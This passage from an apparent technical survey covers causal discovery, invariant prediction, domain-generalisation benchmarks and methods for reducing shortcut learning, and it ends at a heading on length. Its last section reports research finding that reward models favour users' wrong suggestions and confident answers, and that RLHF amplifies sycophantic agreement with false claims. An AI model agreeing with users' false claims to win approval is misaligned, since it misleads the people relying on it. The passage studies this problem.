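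Discovery is harder still when nobody controls the interventions. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters. Experts judged which of 71 types of corporate action directly affect which of 11 items in the companies' accounts. The researchers used AUC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well each method ranked these direct effects above the other pairs of action and item.

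Discovery methods scored between 0.53 and 0.70 at ranking the items for each action, while a simple correlation between actions and later changes scored 0.82. But ranking items by how often the experts had linked them to other actions scored 0.86 without using any of the company data, so this comparison rewards methods for finding items that many actions affect. Ranking the actions for each item removes that advantage, and on that task correlation scored 0.64 and no discovery method scored above 0.58.

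Part of this failure is due to the data. Forty of the 71 actions had too few cases to reliably detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. A typical action also shared its quarter with another action at the same company 89% of the time. For items such as income and cash flow, adjusting for the other causes in the experts' graph lowered the AUC of a simple before-and-after comparison from 0.65 to 0.53. The experts' labels are judgements rather than experimental results, so some of the apparent errors may be correct.

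### Finding causal variables in images and text

All these methods start with a table of meaningful variables, which raw images and text don't provide. No single pixel in an image stands for a cow or a field, and the writer's opinion and the film's genre have to be inferred from the words of a film review. Causal representation learning tries to recover such hidden factors, and the causal graph that connects them, from the raw data.

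Suppose two independent factors determine an image, the brightness of a lamp (b) and the size of an object (s), both with a standard Gaussian distribution. Now define two other quantities:

u = (b + s)/√2

v = (b − s)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and have the same distribution as b and s. Anyone who knows u and v can work out b and s, so a model based on u and v can produce the same images with the same probabilities. But turning up the lamp changes both u and v, so neither corresponds to anything a person could adjust separately.

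Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for any set of two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many alternatives that mix those factors together fit the data equally well. Unlabelled, independent samples therefore can't identify the right factors without further assumptions about the factors or how they produce the data.

Interventions can supply the missing information. If some images come from a room where someone changed only the lamp, the distribution of b changes but that of s doesn't, whereas those of u and v both change. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) describes a method that builds on this idea. The method assumes that the factors affect one another through linear equations with Gaussian noise, and that the same factors always produce the same image. Given one environment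 per factor, in which only that factor is intervened on, it can in theory recover the factors and their graph.

Another approach uses several views of the same situation, such as a photograph and a sensor reading. If the views depend on different but overlapping sets of factors, a method can use what they have in common to separate the shared factors from the rest, but not necessarily from one another. A further approach uses sequences in which interventions occur over time.

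Gamella and colleagues tested one method of each kind on a light tunnel, which is a box containing a coloured lamp, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several sensors. The true factors were the settings for red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. No method recovered them consistently.

The researchers ran the method that uses interventions on 60,000 images. On simulated images of the tunnel, the average correlation between the recovered and true factors was 0.89. On real photographs it was 0.29, and the method produced very different graphs in each of five runs. This is probably because real photographs contain noise, so the same settings don't always produce the same image. The photographs did contain the necessary information, since an ordinary network trained with the correct settings as labels could predict those settings from them.

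The multiview method failed to separate the angles of the two filters, even when one view included a sensor reading that almost perfectly matched one of the angles. Most of the methods also failed on simulated data. The experiment tests only whether methods can recover factors from images and sensor readings. It can't show whether the methods' assumptions about causal relations between factors are realistic, because the researchers chose those relations.

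Other assumptions can replace interventions. Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention*, use data from a single environment and assume that an ordinary classifier has learned only the spurious feature. They then select training examples so that the classifier's predictions no longer correlate with the label, which imitates an intervention on that feature. If the classifier has instead learned the causal feature, this procedure removes the useful signal.

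Few real datasets come with known factors, so researchers sometimes judge a representation by how accurately it predicts under new conditions. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives theoretical evidence that this can be a reliable substitute if non-causal correlations with the label reverse, or become weak enough, in the test data. If those correlations persist, a model can use them and still score well. Coloured MNIST meets the condition because colour indicates the wrong label in 90% of its test images.

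## Invariance across environments as a test of causation

Invariance is the property that the relation between chosen features and the target is the same in every environment, such as every hospital in a study. Researchers use it to look for causes when they don't know the causal graph, and to train models that keep working in new places. Both uses rest on the same argument:

1. A causal mechanism stays the same when other parts of the system change.
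2. Environments differ because of changes to other parts of the system, and not to the mechanism that produces the target.
3. Given all of its direct causes, the target therefore has the same distribution in every environment.
4. A relation that varies between environments can't be the target's full causal mechanism. A relation that holds in all of them is a candidate.
5. A predictor built on the causal mechanism should also work in a new environment.

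The first premise underlies do(X = x), which replaces the equation for X and leaves the others unchanged. The second premise is about the data and can be false. For example, two hospitals might treat a disease differently, so the same risk factors lead to different outcomes.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this argument into a statistical procedure. An analyst tests every possible set of features, including the empty set, to see whether its relation to the target is the same in all environments. The procedure returns the features common to all the sets that pass.

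Suppose the true graph is X1 → Y → X2, where X1 is exposure to an air pollutant, Y is the severity of a lung disease and X2 is the amount of coughing. Measured as differences from the average, they follow two equations:

Y = X1 + noise

X2 = Y + noise

At a baseline hospital, X1 and both noise terms are Gaussian with variance 1. At a second hospital, exposure varies more between patients, so X1 has variance 3. At a third, staff record coughing less precisely, which raises the variance of the noise in X2 to 3. The table gives the best linear prediction of Y from each set of features, followed by the variance of its error.

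| Features | Baseline | Exposure varies more | Coughing recorded less precisely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | average; 2 | average; 4 | average; 2 |
| X1 | X1; 1 | X1; 1 | X1; 1 |
| X2 | 0.67 X2; 0.67 | 0.8 X2; 0.8 | 0.4 X2; 1.2 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2; 0.5 | 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2; 0.5 | 0.75 X1 + 0.25 X2; 0.75 |

If the analyst has data from the first two hospitals, {X1} and {X1, X2} both pass. The set that includes coughing passes because the disease leads to coughing in the same way at both hospitals. A stable relation can therefore include an effect of the target, which is why the procedure takes the intersection. Only X1 is in both sets, so the procedure correctly returns X1.

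If the analyst instead has data from the first and third hospitals, {X1} passes again, but so does the empty set. Recording coughing differently doesn't change the disease, so its severity has the same distribution at both hospitals. The intersection of {X1} and the empty set is empty, so the procedure returns no causes. This is the right answer given the data, because a graph in which the disease affects X1 would fit them equally well. The procedure can identify a cause of Y only if the environments differ in something that affects Y.

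With data from all three hospitals, only {X1} passes. Adding environments can rule out more sets, so with unlimited data the list of identified causes can grow but never shrink. With a single environment, the list is always empty.

If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant set at most 5% of the time, the procedure returns a false cause at most 5% of the time. The returned features belong to every set that passed, so the procedure can return a false cause only if the test rejected the set of true causes. The guarantee doesn't require faithfulness, and the analyst doesn't need to know what changed between environments.

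The test requires the set of true causes to be invariant. Peters and colleagues prove this for linear models in which the features include all direct causes of the target, nothing intervenes on the target itself, and the target's noise is independent of its causes. A hidden common cause can break the last condition. If every set of features fails the test, one of these assumptions is probably wrong.

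Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from experiments that knocked out genes. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the knockout experiments than in undisturbed cells, so the empty set failed. Among cells with the same activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the activity of YMR321C did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so the set containing only YPL273W passed. The procedure would identify YPL273W as a cause only if every set without it failed.

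Testing every set of features soon becomes impractical, since 20 features form more than a million sets. Analysts with data from one source can create environments by splitting the data, but only on a variable that the target doesn't affect, such as something that happened earlier. Splitting patients by how much they cough, which the disease affects, would change the relation between exposure and disease within each group.

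### How large a shift has to be

Invariance doesn't guarantee that a causal predictor will be the most accurate one in a new environment. Suppose a developer trains two models at the baseline hospital and uses them at a hospital where the noise in coughing has variance b. The causal model predicts Y from X1 alone, and its error has variance 1 whatever b is. The other model predicts 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2. Its error is half the noise in the disease minus half the noise in coughing, so it has this variance:

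0.25 × (1 + b)

At the baseline, where b is 1, the error of the model with both features has variance 0.5, half that of the causal model. The causal model is better once b exceeds 3. At b = 9 the variance for the model with both features is 2.5, and it grows without limit as b increases. If the relation reversed, so that sicker patients coughed less (perhaps because they received cough medicine), the variance would be 3.5 even with b at 1.

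The causal model therefore has the smallest worst-case error if the features can change without limit, but the model that uses all the features is better when the changes are small. Much of the dispute over causal features is about how much the features change in real data.

### Invariant risk minimisation

For raw data such as images, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a network to compute its own features, called a representation. Write Φ for the representation, w for a classifier that predicts the label from it, and R_e for the average error in environment e. The objective is:

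minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

such that, for every e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error R_e than w

Invariance requires the same classifier to be the best possible in every training environment. In Coloured MNIST, the best classifier based on colour differs between the two training sets, but the best one based on shape is the same in both.

This problem is hard to solve directly because each candidate representation requires finding the best classifier in every environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* therefore proposes a simpler version, which treats the network's output as Φ, multiplies it by a number w fixed at 1, and adds a penalty:

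minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (gradient of R_e(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

If making all the outputs slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error in some environment, the gradient there isn't zero and the network is penalized. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) points out that using a single number as the classifier allows exactly the same invariant predictors as using any linear classifier.

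Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed when the objective finds the right features. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation of others varies. They assumed unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective itself.

When the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM needs more training environments than there are unstable features. For example, suppose an image has two unstable features, colour and background, each with noise of variance 1. In the first environment, colour averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other, and background averages +1 and −1. In the second, colour averages +1 and −1, and background averages +2 and −2. Both features are unstable, but their sum averages +3 and −3 in both environments, with the same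 amount of noise. The best classifier based on the sum is therefore the same in both, so the sum meets IRM's condition.

Using the sum also lowers the training error, so a model that uses it scores better on the objective than one that relies on the stable features alone. A third environment in which both features had strength 2 would expose the problem, because the sum would average +4 and −4. Real images may have thousands of unstable features, and most datasets have fewer environments than that.

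With nonlinear data, even many environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features on inputs like those in the training environments and all features on other inputs. Almost no training data are of the second kind, so the penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly all inputs are of the second kind, and the predictor behaves like an ordinary one. If the unstable correlations reverse, its accuracy can be close to zero.

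The proof shows that IRM's penalty can't rule out such a predictor, but not that training would find it. To rule it out, the training environments would have to cover nearly the whole range of possible environments, and with that coverage ordinary training should also work. The same problem affects related methods such as risk extrapolation (REx), which penalises differences in error between environments.

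### The cost of enforcing the wrong invariance

IRM requires the label to have the same distribution in every environment among inputs with the same representation. This condition suits features that cause the label, but it can exclude useful features that the label causes. Suppose that at every hospital, 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy patients cough. Among patients who cough, 31% are ill at a hospital where 10% of all patients are ill, and 80% are ill at a hospital where half of all patients are. The disease causes coughing in the same way at both hospitals, but a predictor that satisfied IRM's condition couldn't rely on coughing.

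For an anti-causal feature like coughing, the appropriate condition compares patients with the same diagnosis, but that condition can exclude a cause. Suppose 30% of people exposed to a pollutant become ill, compared with 10% of other people, at every hospital. If half of the patients at one hospital and 80% at another were exposed, then 75% of the ill patients at the first and 92% at the second were exposed. Exposure therefore depends on the hospital even among patients with the same diagnosis, and a model trained to remove that dependence would have to discard exposure, a stable cause of the illness.

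Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, present SaCRL, a method that tries to choose the right condition from the data. It considers these two conditions and a third, which requires the representation to have the same overall distribution in every environment. The third is for cases where a hidden factor affects both the label and some of the features. During training, the method measures how much the representation violates each condition and gives the most weight to the one it violates least. The objective also includes prediction error, because a representation that was the same for every input would satisfy two of the conditions but be useless.

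In tests based on published causal networks, where the correct structure was known, SaCRL chose it in 75% to 95% of runs. It also had the highest accuracy on Coloured MNIST, at 45.2%, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training and 21.3% for IRM. According to Behnam and Wang, IRM scored low because it enforces the wrong condition for Coloured MNIST, where the label determines the colour.

That explanation is doubtful. A digit's shape predicts the label equally well in both training sets, so it satisfies IRM's condition too, and IRM doesn't have to discard it. A method that enforced the supposedly correct condition from the start scored only 10.3%. All the scores are also below the 50% expected from guessing, and Behnam and Wang chose the strength of the penalty using accuracy in the test environment. Veitch and colleagues provide better evidence that enforcing the wrong condition does harm.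 With Amazon reviews, they found that penalising the wrong dependence made a model more sensitive to sentiment.

SaCRL's results on ordinary images depend on how much of the network it trains. One test used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. The model trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth. With most of the network frozen, SaCRL averaged 64.3%, compared with 62.2% for ordinary training. When Behnam and Wang trained the whole network and tested it on photographs, SaCRL scored 95.0% and ordinary training 95.1%. Statistical tests also rejected all three conditions for every choice of training styles, so the structure SaCRL selected was at best an approximation.

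### Causal features on 16 real tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the argument's conclusion directly on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables of meaningful features, such as a person's age or education, so the researchers could judge from published research which features were causes. Each task had several domains, or environments, such as different regions or groups of people.

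They compared models trained on different sets of features. "Causal" features almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them. "Arguably causal" features also include those that may affect the target, or that both affect it and are affected by it. In the diabetes task, 4 of the 25 features were causal, including education and past smoking. Another 13, such as obesity and diet, were arguably causal, and six were anti-causal, including high blood pressure and heart disease.

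For each set, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, including boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed for robustness. They tuned the models on the training domains and tested them on new data from those domains and from a domain left out of training.

In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the original and new domains, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy in the new domain than models with only causal features. Models with only causal features lost less accuracy in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain.

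Methods designed to find causal or invariant features did no better. IRM, REx and similar methods never improved on standard models that used the arguably causal features in the eight tasks where the researchers could run them. Invariant causal prediction returned a cause in only one of the six tasks where they tried it. The PC algorithm returned causes in four of 14 tasks, but in one task it listed weeks worked as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly an effect.

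The causal models had much less information. In two tasks using intensive care records, they had 5 features out of 7,491, and in seven tasks they did little more than predict the more common outcome. Having so few features explains some of their poor accuracy, but someone who restricted a real model to well-established causes would face the same problem. Models with the larger sets of arguably causal features did better, and in 15 tasks their loss of accuracy in the new domain was indistinguishable from that of models with all the features.

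Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in labelling the features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal sets, and tried 500 random subsets for each task. The only subsets that clearly outperformed the full set came from the task of predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Those subsets all left out the skill the question tested, which almost certainly affects the answer.

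Nastl and Hardt write that "our findings don't contradict the theory". The theory assumes that the features include all direct causes of the outcome and that domains differ only through interventions on the features. Under these assumptions, predicting from the causal features gives the smallest worst-case error. Their simulations confirmed that causal features do better only under strong shifts. Nastl and Hardt conclude that common tabular datasets are unlikely to meet the assumptions, and that the burden is on proponents of causal methods to provide real datasets where the methods succeed.

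They also suggest why using every feature works. Suppose two domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people of each kind have the same chance of the outcome in both. Then the best possible predictor in one domain is also the best in the other, whether or not its features are causal. But causal effects can vary between places. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

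### Causal features whose relation to the target shifts

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) examined how much each feature's relation to the target changed between domains in Nastl and Hardt's data, using three tasks with especially large gaps between the causal and full models. The relation changed most for many of the features labelled causal or arguably causal, including place of birth and race in the income prediction task. It hardly changed for many of the other features, so a model with all the features could rely on them.

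Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels are wrong or there are hidden confounders. A hidden confounder can make the apparent effect of a real cause unstable. Suppose each unit of exposure to a pollutant raises the severity of a disease by 1 point everywhere. In one region, poorer people have more exposure and worse health for other reasons, which adds 0.5 points to the apparent effect. In another region, exposure is unrelated to poverty. A model without data on poverty would learn an effect of 1.5 in the first region, but the correct figure for predictions in the second is 1. Effect modifiers are a third explanation, because a real effect can differ between regions, as with class sizes.

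To show when causal features do help, Machlanski and colleagues simulated a target that depended on one causal feature and several features they called non-causal. The model with all the features was more accurate when the non-causal features kept the same relation to the target in the test data, but the model with only the causal feature was more accurate when that relation changed sign. This confirms the theory's prediction but doesn't show how often such reversals happen in real data. The simulation also computes the target from the "non-causal" features, so if that formula is read as a structural equation, they are causes whose effects reverse.

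Their analysis of the real data is the stronger reply. It suggests that the 16 tasks tested features that experts believed were causal, not complete mechanisms that stay the same across domains. Still, an analyst who needs to predict in a new domain usually cannot check that all the relevant causes are in the data.

### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut intact

Domain generalisation is the task of training a model in some environments so that it works in new ones. Researchers often measure it with two collections of datasets, DomainBed and WILDS. No method has consistently outperformed ordinary training on these benchmarks.

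Across many models, the benchmarks also tend to show that higher accuracy on data like the training data goes with higher accuracy in the new environment, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. If models gained accuracy in training by using harmful shortcuts, one would expect the opposite. Some researchers have therefore taken the pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations, meaning those that improve accuracy in training but reduce it elsewhere, are rare in practice.

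Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the benchmarks are responsible. A test can reveal a model's reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut becomes misleading in the test data. They derive conditions under which this happens and prove that accuracy on the line then disappears. Most of the leading datasets they examined showed the pattern, so those datasets are poor tests of resistance to shortcuts.

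For example, *Spawrious* describes a WILDS dataset of images from African and non-African regions, which have different mixes of labels. The test images come from later years, but they don't reverse the correlations in the training data.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a case where the shortcut does fail. In a collection of chest X-rays, many images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. A model that looked for the tube would miss patients who had not yet been treated. To find better tests, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change correlations in real data.

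Invariance methods do have some advantage when researchers make the shortcut fail. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to clinical data and reversed them in the test data. Domain generalisation methods significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the correlation was so extreme that ordinary models relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Even then, they were far less accurate than an ordinary model trained without the artificial correlation. Harder benchmarks alone would therefore not show that the existing methods work well.

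*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for this weakness. Methods that rely on invariant prediction are guaranteed to work only if the training environments cover every combination of causal and spurious factors, and a researcher with a few environments can't check that they do. A representation must also keep all the information about the causal factors, including information that isn't needed in training but may be needed elsewhere. A penalty that removes differences between environments can remove some of this information. Vuong and colleagues argue that ensembles help models keep it, and note that some ensemble methods substantially outperform ordinary training on the benchmarks.

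### Averages that hide failures

A benchmark can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain many examples on which the pattern reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such examples with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. They then used an optimiser to search for a subset of a given size on which models with higher accuracy in the training environments had lower accuracy. They also measured the reversal on models not used in the search, to check that it was not specific to the models that were.

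The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower between the two accuracies.

| Test data | All examples | Subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs of objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
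| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches from PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was +0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. The overall correlation can be positive even when the correlation on most examples is negative, because accuracy may vary much more on the remaining examples. Suppose a stronger model is 2 points less accurate than a weaker one on 77% of the X-rays and 20 points more accurate on the other 23%. Its overall accuracy is still about 3 points higher.

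Difficulty alone did not explain the negative correlation in these subsets. The correlation was close to zero on the examples that models most often misclassified, and it remained strongly positive on random subsets. The negative correlation was weaker but still present when the search and the final check used different families of network. In the wildlife photographs, the selected images tended to show partly hidden animals or come from infrared cameras, while the others looked more like the training images. Certain conditions of the lining of the lungs were more common in the selected X-rays (68%) than overall (61%).

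These results show that improving a model in its training environments can make it worse on a large part of a new one. They don't identify the features responsible. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to spurious correlations, but differences in how hospitals label X-rays might also produce it. The pattern didn't appear in models trained on both images and text but not specifically for these tasks. The researchers caution that this isn't evidence of robustness, because those models may already have seen the test data, or both sets of images may have been equally new to them.

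### What each side has established

Nastl and Hardt showed that, on common tabular datasets, restricting a model to features that experts consider causal lowers average accuracy and doesn't make the model more stable. None of the replies offers a real tabular dataset where the causal model performs better, but they show that accuracy on the line is weak evidence against harmful shortcuts, and that models which do better on average can do worse for many individuals. Nastl and Hardt compared average accuracy, so their results don't rule out such losses in their own tasks.

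The two sides agree that causal features should help most when a strong non-causal correlation breaks. Nastl and Hardt point to two medical tasks where earlier research suggests this happens: predicting deaths from pneumonia among patients outside hospital, and predicting deaths in hospital after the clinical record system changes. In both cases, a developer could know in advance which correlations were likely to fail and remove only the features that depend on them.

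## Training methods that reduce reliance on shortcuts

Developers who know or can guess which correlation is likely to fail can train a model to ignore that cue. Depending on the method, they may need a label for the cue in each example, a small balanced dataset, a way to edit the cue, or a person's judgement about features inside the model. Unlike invariant risk minimisation, these methods don't require data from several environments.

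### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced Waterbirds, a dataset with a deliberate shortcut that has become a standard test. They placed photographs of birds on new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
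|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule based only on the background would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on every image in the two small groups. Average accuracy would hide this problem, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. With ordinary training, a network pretrained on ImageNet had 97.0% average accuracy but only 63.7% worst-group accuracy.

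### Reweighting and group distributionally robust optimisation

The simplest remedy is to give each group the same total weight in training. In the Waterbirds dataset, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues did this by sampling equally often from each group, which raised worst-group accuracy to 88.0%.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal accuracy, because some groups are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

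min_θ max_g E_{(x, y) ~ P_g} [ ℓ(θ; (x, y)) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, P_g for the distribution of examples in group g, and ℓ for the loss on one example. Training alternates between two updates:

1. Take an example and multiply its group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the network's loss on that example. Then rescale all the group weights so that they add up to 1.
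2. Adjust the network to reduce its loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds. Its advantage was larger on MultiNLI, a language inference dataset in which words like "never" correlate with contradictions. Group DRO scored 77.7% there, compared with 64.8% for reweighting and 66.4% for ordinary training.

The group DRO objective doesn't help if the network can memorise every training example. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so there is almost nothing left to minimise. With standard settings on CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for hair colour, group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues then used a much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevented memorisation. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%, while that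 of ordinary training with the same penalty fell to 37.8%.

Both reweighting and group DRO need a group label for every training example, though not for the images the model later classifies.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network can learn to recognise birds but still misclassify them because it gives too much weight to the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on ordinary test images. Even a network trained only on images where the background matched the bird reached 94% against grey, compared with 38.4% on ordinary images.

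Their method, deep feature reweighting, changes only those weights:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Discard its last layer, which turns the network's features into a prediction.
3. Train a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

The balanced data should be new to the network, since reusing training examples worked less well. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. Just Train Twice, another method in the comparison, uses a first network to find examples that probably contradict the shortcut, then gives those examples more weight when training a second network.

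| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 (98.1) | 46.9 (95.3) | 65.9 (82.8) |
| Just Train Twice | Validation data, for tuning | 86.7 (93.3) | 81.1 (88.0) | 72.6 (78.6) |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 91.4 (93.5) | 88.9 (92.9) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation data | 92.9 (94.2) | 88.3 (91.3) | 74.7 (82.1) |

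Ordinary training scored 11 points higher on Waterbirds here than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little. More importantly, last-layer retraining roughly matched group DRO while using far fewer group labels.

Last-layer retraining can work only if the earlier layers contain the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment in which Shah and colleagues paired digits with photographs of cars and trucks. When the digit matched the photograph in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer classified the photographs almost as well as a network trained on photographs alone. It did much worse when the digit always matched.

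### Changing the cue and keeping the label

Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of training examples with the cue changed and the label kept the same. If a developer added a copy of every Waterbirds training image with the opposite background, the training set would contain 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds on each background. The background would then no longer help predict the type of bird.

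A developer who chooses the new cue at random doesn't need group labels, but must be able to change the cue without changing anything that determines the label. This is feasible for image backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on images that combined objects and backgrounds at random. The network became significantly more accurate on new combinations, including objects placed on paintings.

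Text is harder to edit. Some of Ravuru and Srivastava's automated edits changed the correct label, and training on such examples would teach a model mistakes. Ye and colleagues describe an alternative called LISA, which blends existing examples instead of editing them. For instance, it can mix two examples with the same label from different domains, so that the label is no longer associated with one domain's cues.

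### Removing features inside the model

Developers can also change what a model computes from the input. Single neurons are often unsuitable targets because they respond to several unrelated things. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use finer-grained features that people can interpret. A sparse feature circuit is the small network of such features that causally contributes to a particular behaviour of the model. Their method for removing shortcuts, SHIFT, uses these circuits in three steps:

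1. Find the features that affect a classifier's output.
2. Ask a person to judge which of them are irrelevant to the task.
3. Ablate those features, meaning remove their contribution to the computation.

Marks and colleagues report that a classifier generalises better after a person inspects the features in its circuit and removes those that seem irrelevant to the task. A circuit contains only features that affect the output, whereas a probe can find information that the model never uses. However, the method depends on the person's judgement, and some features, such as ventilator use in intensive care records, are hard to classify.

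### Separating features in medical images

Feature disentanglement trains a network from the start to keep information about the cue apart from information about the task. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several versions of this approach. Most of them split the network's representation of an image into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the cue, and minimise

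½ (loss in predicting the disease from z₁ + loss in predicting the cue from z₂) + λ D(z₁, z₂)

D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other, and λ sets its weight. One choice for D is distance correlation, which is zero only if the parts are independent. Another is mutual information, which a second network has to estimate. Müller and Berens also tested an adversarial method, which trains a single representation so that a classifier can't predict the cue from it.

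The experiments used chest X-rays and retinal scans. For the X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the cue was the patient's sex. For the retinal scans, the task was to detect deposits called drusen, and the cue was an artificial image filter. The cue matched the label in 95% of training images. The table gives the AUC on the original test images, then on images where the correlation was reversed. Rebalancing means repeating images from the rare combinations of cue and label.

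| Method | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 → 0.46 | 0.99 → 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 → 0.84 | 0.99 → 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 → 0.64 | 0.99 → 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 → 0.49 | 0.99 → 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 → 0.85 | 0.99 → 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 → 0.85 | 0.98 → 0.97 |

Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with disentanglement works best. The results on retinal scans support this, but on the chest X-rays rebalancing alone did almost as well as any other method, and the differences between the best methods were smaller than the variation between runs. Training with mutual information estimation took 52 minutes on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

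Rebalancing reduced reliance on the patient's sex, but a simple classifier could still identify sex from z₁ with 67% accuracy, compared with 85% after ordinary training and 54% when the researchers added distance correlation. The benefits of all the methods depended on the strength of the shortcut. In a similar test with handwritten digits, the methods made little difference when the cue matched the label in 85% of training images or fewer.

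### Biases in reward models

Developers usually train reward models, which score a language model's answers, on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the usual model of people's choices is

P(people prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the reward model has learned a shortcut, this training makes the language model more likely to exploit it.

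Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found such shortcuts in all five reward models they tested, including some of the best available. To test for agreement with users, they took questions for which a model had scored the right answer highest and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The models also favoured confident answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy in choosing them over wrong ones by an average of 22.6%.

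Even a small preference for agreement can have a large effect on the language model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of RLHF that multiplies each answer's probability by a factor depending on its score:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

The constant β sets how strongly training favors higher-scoring answers. Suppose a language model agrees with a user's false claim 40% of the time, and each agreeing answer scores 1 point higher than each answer that corrects the user. Training raises the rate of agreement to 64% with β = 1 and to 83% with β = 2. Shapira and colleagues trace the higher scores to people's preference for agreeable answers, and derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps training from increasing it, which would be 1 point in this example.

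### Why length is a hard case

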